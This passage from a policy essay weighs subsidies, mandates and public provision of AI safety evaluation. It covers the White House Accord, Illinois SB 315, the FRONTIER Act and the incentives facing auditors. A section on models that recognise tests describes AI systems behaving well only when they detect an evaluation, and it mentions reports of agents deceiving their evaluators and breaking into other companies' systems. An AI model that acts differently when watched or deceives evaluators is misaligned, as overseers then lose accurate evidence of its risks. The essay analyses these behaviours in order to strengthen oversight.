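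A set of questions is not quite a public good, since using it openly can exhaust it. Knowledge of how to build tests is much closer to one. Esposito and Zhang recommend publishing the procedures, keeping the current questions secret, and paying for new ones with public or partly public money. Their argument supports subsidising research on methods and a steady supply of new questions much more than it supports paying a developer to rerun an old test.

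Secrecy may also have side effects. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six developers and 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. Keeping test questions and their weighting secret narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, so this result should not deter a government from keeping questions secret, but it is a reason to check afterwards whether secrecy worked.

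### Buyers who cannot judge a test

Dave and colleagues describe an AI system's abilities as a credence good, something whose quality the buyer cannot judge directly, even after using it. A safety evaluation is also a credence good for the people who rely on it. A hospital choosing an AI system sees that the system passed, but not whether the evaluator looked hard for problems. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether someone softened or withheld bad findings.

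A developer who pays for a demanding evaluation may get no more credit than one who pays for an easy evaluation. Patients have similar trouble judging doctors, but in health care the person who lacks information is also the buyer. In AI, the developer buys the evaluation and often knows more about the model than the evaluator does, while customers and bystanders lack the information. Lowering the price to the developer would not help customers and bystanders judge the result.

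### The White House Accord as a baseline

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. It is a useful baseline for what American developers will promise without compulsion. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers of control:

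- The company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for dangerous abilities in cyberattack, biology and chemistry, and for unintended access to computer systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the response.

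The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might reduce the shortage of shared methods. The four layers do not include a duty to publish results, so customers may remain as poorly informed as before.

The accord is voluntary. According to the National Law Review, it imposes no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, names no auditors and sets no detailed standard for what they must test. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist cited by Nautilus, noted that it doesn't define terms such as "alignment" or offer a way to measure them.

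In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the US committee that screens foreign investment criticises the wording of the AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders. That committee's agreements must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the accord, the signatories say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, a statement nobody could show to be false. The criticism is fair but slightly overstated, because the companies also declare that they "are committed to doing this", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

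That sentence could matter in law. Mehta told WBOI that the main legal route he knew of was the Federal Trade Commission's power over deceptive business practices. If a company publicly promises an audit and does not get one, the commission could argue that the company deceived the public. Deception would be easier to show if there were no audit than if there were a weak one, because the accord does not define a good audit.

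CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. Outsiders can now check whether each company has hired an auditor, which is progress, but they still cannot tell what the auditor will be allowed to see.

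Sources differ on whether the companies also promised embedded assessment. Sanger reports that they committed to embedding outside experts in the development process, but the accord's third layer mentions only an external auditor or evaluator. According to Nautilus, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for embedded evaluators earlier in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had committed to them. An official should probably treat those as promises by individual companies, separate from the accord.

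Sanger compares the accord to the voluntary pledges that President Biden obtained from many of the same companies in 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write them, said the government knew at the time that pledges would not be enough and followed them with an executive order. Trump later overrode that order. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) presents the September accord as a retreat from the government review of unreleased models that Trump had ordered in June, although that review was also voluntary.

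Because of the accord, a government that now subsidised each signatory's first external audit might pay for something the company was going to buy anyway. If the companies keep their word, a mandate would also add less testing than it would have before the accord. It would mainly add a standard, a penalty, and coverage of companies that did not sign. Microsoft, for example, was not among the six signatories, though it has agreed to let the American testing centre evaluate its models.

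### A service the buyer may regret

A child usually gains from going to school, and a patient usually wants the treatment to succeed, but a developer who commissions an evaluation may lose a product launch because of it. OpenAI announced in September that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns, Nautilus reports. Finding such a problem early may save the company from something worse, but it is still expensive.

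The risk of delay weakens the case for subsidising evaluation. Suppose an evaluation costs $2 million and has a one in ten chance of causing a delay that costs $50 million. Before counting any benefits, the developer expects to lose $7 million. If the government pays half the evaluator's fee, the expected loss falls to $6 million, a reduction of only 14 per cent. The developer could save much more by hiring an evaluator who is unlikely to find anything, and the government would pay half of that fee too.

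Lawrence Summers' argument for mandates is also much weaker when the buyer may regret the purchase, so a duty to evaluate would work partly as a tax on developing frontier models. But this is easier to defend than the childbirth mandates, which the women who benefited ended up paying for, because the developer and its customers pay for a risk that the developer's product creates for other people.

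### A handful of buyers

Half a dozen frontier developers are too few for an equivalent of the RAND health insurance experiment. One new chief executive might change total spending on evaluation by more than any subsidy, and an official could learn very little from an average elasticity about what Meta would do next year. This uncertainty about how developers would respond makes subsidies risky.

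Having few buyers makes it more practical for governments to require evaluation or provide it themselves. A regulator overseeing six or ten companies can read every report and visit every office, but it could not monitor millions of parents this closely. A public institute can aim to test every important new model. The government could also negotiate a separate arrangement with each developer, though it would have to avoid giving the most persuasive developer the easiest terms.

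When governments choose between fixing the price of safety testing and fixing its quantity, Weitzman's point that several producers can offset one another's errors does not apply. If Google tests twice as much as it needs to and xAI tests half as much, Google's extra testing does not make xAI's model any safer. This favours setting a minimum amount of testing that every developer must do.

Fair access is a main reason for public schooling and health care, but it hardly applies to AI evaluation. A child whose parents cannot afford school has a strong claim to public help. It is hard to make the same claim for some of the world's largest technology companies, which can afford to have their models tested. Small developers might struggle with the fixed cost of an evaluation, but a law can exempt companies below a certain size. A government may still have other good reasons to do evaluations itself,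 such as the need for secrecy or the difficulty of specifying the service.

### No agreed standard and no right to a second opinion

There is no settled definition of a good AI safety evaluation. If a law requires one anyway, developers may do the cheapest thing that fits its wording. Subsidies have the same problem, since the government needs a definition to decide who qualifies. The National Law Review adds that detailed technical rules could soon become obsolete.

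Hart and colleagues' argument about incomplete contracts therefore applies quite well to AI evaluation and favours public provision. A public evaluator that notices an unexpected danger can investigate it without renegotiating a contract. But public ownership does not fill the gaps in the science of evaluation, and a civil servant may find it harder to admit those gaps after spending public money on a test.

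Access is a larger difference. A patient who doubts a diagnosis can see another doctor, but anyone who doubts an evaluation of an unreleased model needs the developer's permission to repeat it. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant deeper access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public seldom sees. They also found that developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. Bommasani and colleagues describe "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry.

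This strengthens the case for legal powers, whether a mandate on the developer or a right of entry for a public body, rather than just spending more.

### Models that change within weeks and cross borders

An AI evaluation may be out of date within weeks, whereas vaccines often protect people for years and a good education can last a lifetime. David Robinson, who recently left a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, told KSL that the time between model generations is now "measured in weeks". Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes the model or the software around it, or if people start using it differently.

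A mandate for one evaluation a year would therefore miss most of what matters. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking slow-moving things such as governance at intervals, repeating tests after a major release or incident, and monitoring the fastest-changing parts continuously. They also want each finding to come with conditions under which it expires. Rules like these are harder to write into law than an annual deadline, and a subsidy would cost more because the government would have to keep paying.

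Developers sell the same model in many countries. If Britain pays for a test that leads a developer to fix a dangerous fault, people in Brazil benefit without having paid. Each government therefore has some reason to wait for another to do the testing, much as each developer has a reason to wait for a rival to invent the test. A country can avoid part of this problem by requiring testing as a condition of sale, though developers might withdraw their models from a small market.

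### Models that recognise a test

Headteachers can tidy a school before an inspection, but an inspector's visit will not enable a child to read. Some AI models, by contrast, can recognise a test and behave differently because of it. The clues may be fairly obvious, such as an office computer that contains nothing except three emails about an imaginary fraud. Nautilus mentions emerging reports of agents that deceived their human evaluators, a broader problem that makes good behaviour in a test even harder to interpret.

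No reliable general figure exists for how often models recognise that they are being tested. Researchers can ask a model whether it thinks it is in a test, read the reasoning it writes before it answers, or look for a pattern in its internal activity. These methods can give different results, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. The rate also depends on how realistic the test is, so a percentage measured on one model with one set of tests is a poor guide to the rate for other models or tests.

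Suppose a model does something harmful in 2 per cent of real tasks. It recognises 90 per cent of an evaluator's tests and always behaves well in those, but behaves as usual in the rest. The evaluator will see harm in about 0.2 per cent of tests, a tenth of the real rate.

Running more tests does not correct this underestimate. Increasing the number of tests from 1,000 to 100,000 cuts the standard error of the estimate from about 0.14 percentage points to about 0.014, which makes the evaluator much more certain of the wrong answer. In Esposito and Zhang's formula, the extra tests reduce the noise from ε but do not change the systematic error ξ. If better design cut the share of tests that the model recognised to 50 per cent, even 1,000 tests would give an average estimate of 1 per cent, which is still too low but much closer to the truth.

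An evaluator who knew that the model recognised 90 per cent of tests as tests could correct for this by multiplying the result by ten. In practice the rate is uncertain, and the tests that fool the model may differ from real tasks in other ways. Tests could also overstate the danger, because a model that believes a computer network is simulated might attack it more readily than one it believes is real.

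A government should therefore be very reluctant to pay evaluators by the number of tests they run, because this would reward large batches of cheap, similar tests, which are probably the easiest for a model to recognise. A mandate that specifies a number of tests has the same weakness. It would be better to pay for realistic tests and for evidence of whether the model recognised them. An evaluator needs the developer's records of real use to make tests realistic, and white-box access to look for internal signs that the model recognised them.

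Car regulators have dealt with a simpler version of this problem. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Measuring emissions on the road exposed the difference. Monitoring an AI model in use can also reveal behaviour that tests missed, and the White House Accord includes monitoring during deployment. But monitoring cannot replace testing before release, because an AI model might do a great deal of harm the first time it misbehaves, whereas a car's excess emissions do a little harm each day. An AI model might also behave differently during tests without anyone having programmed it to, which makes it harder to know whom to penalise.

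### What survives of the comparison

Despite these differences, governments can learn from schools and hospitals. Patients and AI users both have to trust experts whose work they cannot judge. A good evaluation also protects people who never use the model, just as vaccination protects people other than the person vaccinated. Both are reasons to expect an unregulated market to provide too little of either service.

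Another similarity is that supply is limited. Like a mandate in a district with one hospital, a sudden mandate for AI evaluation could mainly strengthen the bargaining position of the few people able to do the work. It might also attract people who are not able to do it. Brundage and colleagues consider increasing the number of auditors quickly, without losing quality, one of the field's most urgent problems. The education researchers' advice to build capacity before imposing a duty seems at least as good for AI as it was for schools.

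### Aviation, finance and nuclear power

Some of the differences disappear when AI is compared with an industry that can do great harm to outsiders, such as aviation. Sanger points out that Boeing cannot certify its own aircraft as ready to fly. Aviation has a few large manufacturers, a product sold worldwide, and a regulator that can keep the product out of service, so it is a better guide than schooling to how a mandate might work. Dave and colleagues also cite aviation and clinical trials as fields where compulsory disclosure, independent audits and incident reports make information more reliable than private incentives would.

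Aviation is an imperfect model for AI evaluation because aircraft designs last for decades, engineers understand fairly well how metal fatigues, and a wing bends the same amount whether or not an inspector is watching. Engineers also learned much of what they know about aircraft safety by investigating accidents, which is a poor way to learn about a danger that might be catastrophic the first time.

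Financial auditing offers a better answer to the problem of access. Companies regularly show auditors information that they would never publish, and Brundage and colleagues take this as evidence that AI developers could do so too. Much as in AI, the company pays for the audit, but the people who rely on it are mostly others, in this case investors and lenders. However, an accountant checks last year's figures against established rules, while an AI evaluator usually has to predict what a model will do in situations that nobody has listed.

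Nuclear power is the closest comparison to AI in the scale of possible harm, including harm across borders. Sanger traces the idea of embedding outside experts in AI companies to the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who visit nuclear sites. They work for the agency, so a plant cannot choose a lenient inspector. But much of their job is to account for nuclear material, which is scarce and physical. Someone can steal a model by copying it in a few hours, and because the original stays in place, a similar inventory would not reveal the theft.

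## Requiring evaluation by law

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. California and New York had already passed laws that make the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the yearly audit as a significant step beyond those laws. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0.

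Anyone drafting a mandate has to decide who must comply, what the evaluator examines and when, who reads the result, what happens if the result is bad, and how long everyone has to prepare. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets firm rules on some of these points and leaves others largely to the developers.

### Which developers have to comply

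SB 315 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Twenty thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about two months to do that many. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot avoid the law by splitting the training into stages. The audit and most other duties apply only to developers whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers of such models must still publish basic facts about each one and report serious incidents.

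Computing power is a convenient test because a developer knows before training starts whether the law will apply. But it is a poor measure of danger and gets worse with time. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 5 × 10^25 in three years, and the law would not cover a new model of equal ability.

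The revenue test spares small companies the fixed cost of an audit, but it also exempts a rich laboratory that sells nothing, however dangerous its models are. The main federal proposal, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), partly addresses this by also counting spending. It covers developers that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Because a developer has to meet both conditions, a laboratory with no revenue is still exempt. Anthropic proposed a better test in June. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), its framework would cover developers of very large models if either their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion.

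A legislature can also let officials change the thresholds as the technology changes. The FRONTIER Act lets an official in the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though it tells that official to set each one where it will cover the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient training. If smaller models became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

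### What the auditor checks

The audit in SB 315 is an audit in the narrow sense, a check of conduct against a stated rule. Each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". This describes its approach to ten matters, such as the thresholds it uses to decide that a model is dangerous, its safeguards, its security and its use of models inside the company. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's requirements, which include following its own framework, but does not have to judge whether any model is safe.

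If an auditor checks only whether developers keep their own promises, the more dangerous model can get the cleaner report. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model capable of attacking a power company unless its safeguards stop 99 per cent of attempts to misuse it. It releases one whose safeguards stop 97 per cent, and the auditor reports a deviation. A second developer promises only that a committee of managers will consider the test results before each release. The committee learns that the safeguards stop 60 per cent of attempts and approves the release. The auditor finds that the second developer complied, even though its model is much more dangerous than the first developer's.

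The Act puts some limits on this. The framework is public, so critics can point out that it promises very little. A developer that changes it materially has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. A good auditor could report important findings from that assessment.

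Still, penalizing companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic now keeps both a compliance framework for California's law and other regulation, and a voluntary policy that describes what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law. Separating the two is defensible, since a company may want to try out ambitious commitments without being sued over them. But an auditor in Illinois would presumably check the compliance framework and could ignore the voluntary policy.

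Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from disclosure to independent verification. That is accurate if verification means checking the developer's account of its own conduct.

The FRONTIER Act would require the same kind of yearly audit, but it goes further for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Licensed assessors would judge whether these companies' safeguards are adequate. The bill defines safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

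This question matters most, but it may be impossible to answer at present. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits, and the catastrophe in question would cost $10 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is one in four hundred, the expected loss is $25 billion and it fails. No current test can distinguish these two probabilities. The Illinois auditor has a reasonable prospect of answering its question, though that question is less important.

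Drafters also have to decide which harms count. SB 315 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If a model helped 20,000 fraudsters steal $100,000 each, the victims would lose $2 billion, but probably no single incident would come close to $1 billion. A narrow definition is defensible, because consumer protection law may be a better tool for fraud, but a clean audit under it provides no evidence about such harms.

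### Before release, or once a year

SB 315 sets three schedules for large developers. By the time a developer releases a new model, it has to publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it picks, it has to send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models. The developer is only required to hire an outsider for an annual audit, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first counts as large, whichever is later.

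Because new models arrive every few weeks, an audit report can come out long after the model in question has been replaced. A developer might release a model in February 2028, replace it in April, hire its auditor in September and receive the report in December. The public could first read in January 2029 that the company had skipped half of the tests it promised to run in February. The company might behave better next time, but the report would not help anyone who had used the model.

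A law could instead require an outside evaluation before each release. The EU comes closest to this. Its AI Act requires evaluations but does not specify who carries them out. Developers may sign the accompanying Code of Practice as a way of showing that they comply, and it commits signatories to bringing in qualified independent evaluators as well. Among the exceptions is one for a model that is about as safe as one already assessed. Something like this exception is probably necessary, because if a developer released a model every six weeks and each evaluation took four weeks, its evaluators would spend two-thirds of the year on one client.

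Rules for new models also need to cover altered ones, since developers adjust models constantly. SB 315 requires each developer to explain in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department write the criteria instead. This seems better because a developer in a hurry could not loosen them, provided that officials can keep them up to date.

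### Who reads the report

Under SB 315, the auditor gives its report to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

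It is reasonable for the public to get a redacted report, but harder to see why the state should get one too. The attorney general can ask for access to the report, although the Act again allows redactions. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom of information requests, so the legislators evidently expected officials to get one sometimes, yet they gave officials no express right to it. An attorney general might therefore have to decide whether to sue a developer based on a document the developer edited.

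The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises, take no notes and remove nothing. Those precautions make sense for documents that a foreign intelligence service would want. They also make it difficult to check the audit, because a second auditor could not see what the first had relied on.

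SB 315 does not require an auditor who finds something alarming to tell the state before the report is finished. The Act's protections for employees who report dangers do not mention outside auditors. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October, would require evaluators to report certain imminent risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. This is better, but someone who discovers an imminent danger halfway through an assessment should not have to finish it before reporting.

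SB 315 separately gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The AI agents that broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026 physically hurt nobody, so their developers would probably not have had to report the break-ins on those grounds. However, the bill also covers models that deceive their developer in a way that demonstrates a greater risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act's definition drops the injury requirement, and officials who want to learn from near misses should drop it too.

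### What follows from a bad result

SB 315 does not stop a developer from releasing a model after a bad audit. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, and can do so if the developer broke its own framework, failed to hire an auditor, misled the public or failed to publish what it should have. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

These are small sums for the companies concerned. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $3 million about every half hour. In the example from the previous section, a developer expected to lose $7 million from a demanding evaluation, mostly because of the chance of a delayed launch. If it thought only about money, it would skip the evaluation and pay the $1 million. In practice, a lawsuit from an attorney general is embarrassing and might put off customers, so most developers will probably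 comply. But a low maximum fine makes a mandate partly a price in Weitzman's sense, so the mandate loses some of the certainty that is the reason for fixing a quantity. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for the company with $50 billion in revenue.

The federal proposals would also let the government stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order when a catastrophe is imminent. The developer could then ask for a rapid hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's two main sponsors. The penalty for violating the order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violation would be a crime.

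Anthropic's draft would reverse the sequence by requiring the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before anything stopped. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm to the public if no order is issued.

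There is a case for involving a judge, because an official with a grudge could misuse an emergency power. CNA reports that in June the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, after the Pentagon had banned the company in February. But the FRONTIER Act guards against misuse by providing a hearing after the order, and wrongly pausing a model for a few weeks is a smaller mistake than failing to act on an imminent catastrophe. Calvin's point about the one-sided weighing is hard to answer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim concedes that the draft improves on the Act in some respects, including company security and failures of containment.

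### The laws and proposals side by side

| | Who must comply | Outside evaluation | Main sanction | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations and $500m revenue | None required; developers disclose any they used | Up to $1m per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations and $500m revenue | None required | Up to $1m, then $3m | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
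| Illinois' SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations and $500m revenue | Yearly audit of compliance | Up to $1m, then $3m | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most powerful models, presumed above 10^25 operations | Independent tests of the model, with exceptions | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Code is voluntary; fines under the Act possible since August 2026 |
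| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Over 10^26 operations, $50m revenue and $1bn AI spending in three years | Yearly audit; licensed assessment of the very largest | Emergency orders; up to $10m a day for breaking one | In House committees since July |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The largest developers | Periodic review of the company and its models | Court order to halt a model | Private draft, under revision |
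| Australia's proposed guardrails | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI | Testing, and an assessment of conformity that need not be external | Not settled | Proposed in 2024; not carried into the 2025 National AI Plan |

The California, New York and Illinois laws share a template of definitions and thresholds that began in California (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Only Illinois requires audits (Latham & Watkins, 2026). California's first attempt at such a law, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, relied on disclosure. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours.

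Australia's government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024. They included testing before and after deployment, and an assessment of whether the system met the other guardrails, which the developer, a third party or a public body could carry out. They would have covered much more than the American laws, including uses of AI such as recruitment and medical devices. The National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws instead.

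The federal bills have an uncertain future. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act's referral to two House committees on 23 July as its latest action. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. LaCasse (2026) reports that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune have been negotiating a separate bill in the Senate. After its own draft bill leaked, Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite part of it. The company admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

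That wording matters because both federal bills would override the Illinois audit. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's other main sponsor, defends this as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. A single federal audit would be cheaper than several slightly different state ones. SB 315 has a milder solution, which lets developers satisfy the state's requirements by meeting a federal standard that is at least as strict. Anthropic took a similar view in June, when it opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Hashim objects that the October draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators, so once the state laws were gone, only Congress could tighten the rules.

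### How to tell that a mandate is failing

A mandate can fail even if every company complies with it. An auditor may check that each required document exists without checking whether anybody acted on it. Bullock expects auditors under Anthropic's draft to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit, because anyone could register as an evaluator without meeting a standard. SB 315 requires auditors to be competent, but doesn't assign anyone to judge their competence in advance.

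Signs of box-ticking would be reports that find no material deviations year after year and frameworks that become vaguer at each revision. For comparison, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made auditors check the financial controls of American listed companies, and the research firm Audit Analytics found that they reported ineffective controls at about one company in six in the first year. If the first Illinois audits find nothing wrong at any developer, the most likely explanation is that the auditors did not look hard or that developers promised too little in their frameworks.

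According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, OpenAI objects to the AI provisions of a Massachusetts bill that Anthropic supports, and suggests a requirement like the one in Illinois. A developer recommending the Illinois approach is mildly worrying because it could mean that the audit is easy to pass, though it could also mean that the audit is well designed and practical.

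Companies may also stay just below a threshold. Sarbanes-Oxley's audit of controls at first applied only to companies with more than $75 million of publicly held shares. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that companies with a reason to stay below that line invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders. In AI, the sign of this would be a cluster of models that developers report as slightly under 10^26 operations. Leading developers are unlikely to do this, because they would lose far more in sales than an audit costs. A second-tier developer might, so regulators should also ask companies somewhat below the threshold for computing figures.

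A regulator can easily check whether yearly audits are frequent enough by recording when the developer released each model, when it withdrew it and when the first outside report covering it appeared. If most reports describe models that nobody uses any more, the audits are too slow. Signs of a shortage of evaluators would include late reports, steeply rising fees, requests to postpone the deadline, and the same few people signing reports for several rival developers.

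### Auditors who do not exist yet

The most serious practical objection to SB 315 is the shortage of auditors, since the profession hardly exists. Frontier AI auditing has no qualification and no body that can strike off a bad auditor. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no standards for auditing frontier AI are generally accepted. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, made a similar criticism of a federal blueprint published by OpenAI. It found that the blueprint's most important requirements, including third-party audits, depend on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". On this view, a legislature should build the profession before it requires audits, because a premature mandate will give the work to whoever is willing to sign the audit report.

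Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory that searches early and finds no qualified outside evaluator may go ahead without one, so long as it allows for the extra uncertainty. This exception avoids requiring developers to use evaluators they can't find, but it also gives them a reason to search badly.

The reply is that the profession will not appear until demand is certain, because few people will spend two years learning to audit AI developers if the developers can decide not to buy audits. A law requiring audits from a set date removes that doubt. Illinois left nearly 18 months between the governor's signature and the start of the duty, and the first reports may not appear until late 2028. The FRONTIER Act would set shorter deadlines, with rules for frameworks and for licensing assessors due within 180 days and the first audits due within a year.

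The number of people needed may also be small. If each audit takes ten people four months and ten developers need one, the country would need about 33 full-time auditors. Accounting and law firms already employ many people who can check whether a committee met or whether a company followed its own procedure, and they could hire or borrow a few AI specialists to explain the documents. These figures are guesses, but even if they are too low by a factor of three, 18 months looks like enough for an audit of compliance.

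It looks much less sufficient for judging the models themselves. That work needs people who can, for example, find a dangerous skill that is normally hidden, and most of them already work for developers, public institutes or small non-profits such as METR. A mandate that drew them away with higher pay would not create more experts, and could even reduce the amount of real testing for a year or two. So the objection is weak against what Illinois requires and fairly strong against the assessments in the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic's Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for a duty to hire evaluators and, in parallel, for standards, funding and access to help more of them get started. That is sensible, though the duty may take effect before enough evaluators are trained.

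A mandate also attracts suppliers only if they believe it will last. Someone who founds an audit firm in Chicago today faces the risk that Congress might override SB 315 before the firm does its first audit. That risk is smaller than it seems because both federal bills would also require outside evaluators, so the firm could probably sell its services under either.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley did to auditing

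Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 required the managers of listed companies to assess their financial controls every year, and required the companies to pay an outside auditor to give an opinion on those controls. SB 315 is quite similar, as it also has an outsider check a company's controls and its account of its own conduct.

*SOX Section 404 Material Weakness Disclosures and Audit Fees* (Raghunandan and Rama, 2006) found that the average audit fee at 660 manufacturing companies was 86 per cent higher in 2004, the first year of the new duty, than in 2003. Section 404 may not explain the whole increase, because auditors had just watched the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, and would have been more careful anyway.

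The Sarbanes-Oxley Act reduced the number of auditors but probably improved the audits. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, counted more than 600 small audit firms that stopped auditing listed companies after the Act. These tended to be the worse firms, and their former clients went on to get stricter audits. A likely reason for the improvement is that the Act also created a public board to inspect auditors. Counting firms can therefore be a misleading way to measure supply.

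The deadlines held for large companies after a short delay. Regulators repeatedly postponed the auditor's part for the smallest companies, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010. Statutory deadlines are therefore less firm than the argument for dated mandates requires, at least where compliance is expensive for the companies covered. SB 315 is less exposed to this pressure because it covers only companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Even if a $2 million audit fee doubled, it would be less than 1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

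In 2007 the public board replaced its first, very detailed auditing standard with one that let auditors concentrate on the largest risks. A survey by the Securities and Exchange Commission found that companies' average cost of complying then fell by about a fifth. Some of the early expense evidently came from a poor standard and from inexperience.

Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't strongly support either side of the argument over Illinois. The audits did get done, as those who expect a mandate to create its own supply would predict. But the work went to accountants who had audited listed companies for decades, and who already had examinations, professional bodies and a large supply of graduates. This shows that an existing profession can expand at a higher price, which is much easier than starting a new one. Sarbanes-Oxley is also weak evidence that the Illinois duty came too early, because auditors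 in Illinois have ten clients to serve rather than several thousand.

The board that Sarbanes-Oxley set up finished its first standard only months before the first audits, and had to replace it within three years. Illinois has until January 2028 to write a standard, but SB 315 does not give anyone that job.

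## Choosing who selects, pays and admits the evaluator

Illinois has each developer choose and pay its own auditor, as most laws that require audits do. Under this client-pays model, an evaluator who reports bad news may lose that client and others who hear about it. As a result, every company can meet the audit requirement without the public learning anything.

Suppose an audit firm expects a client to bring in $3 million of profit over the coming years, and thinks a bad report would mean an even chance of losing that client. Honesty then costs the firm $1.5 million on average. If someone else repeats one audit in five and always catches a false report, the penalty for lying has to be more than $7.5 million before honesty pays. In general, honesty pays when

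bF > pV,

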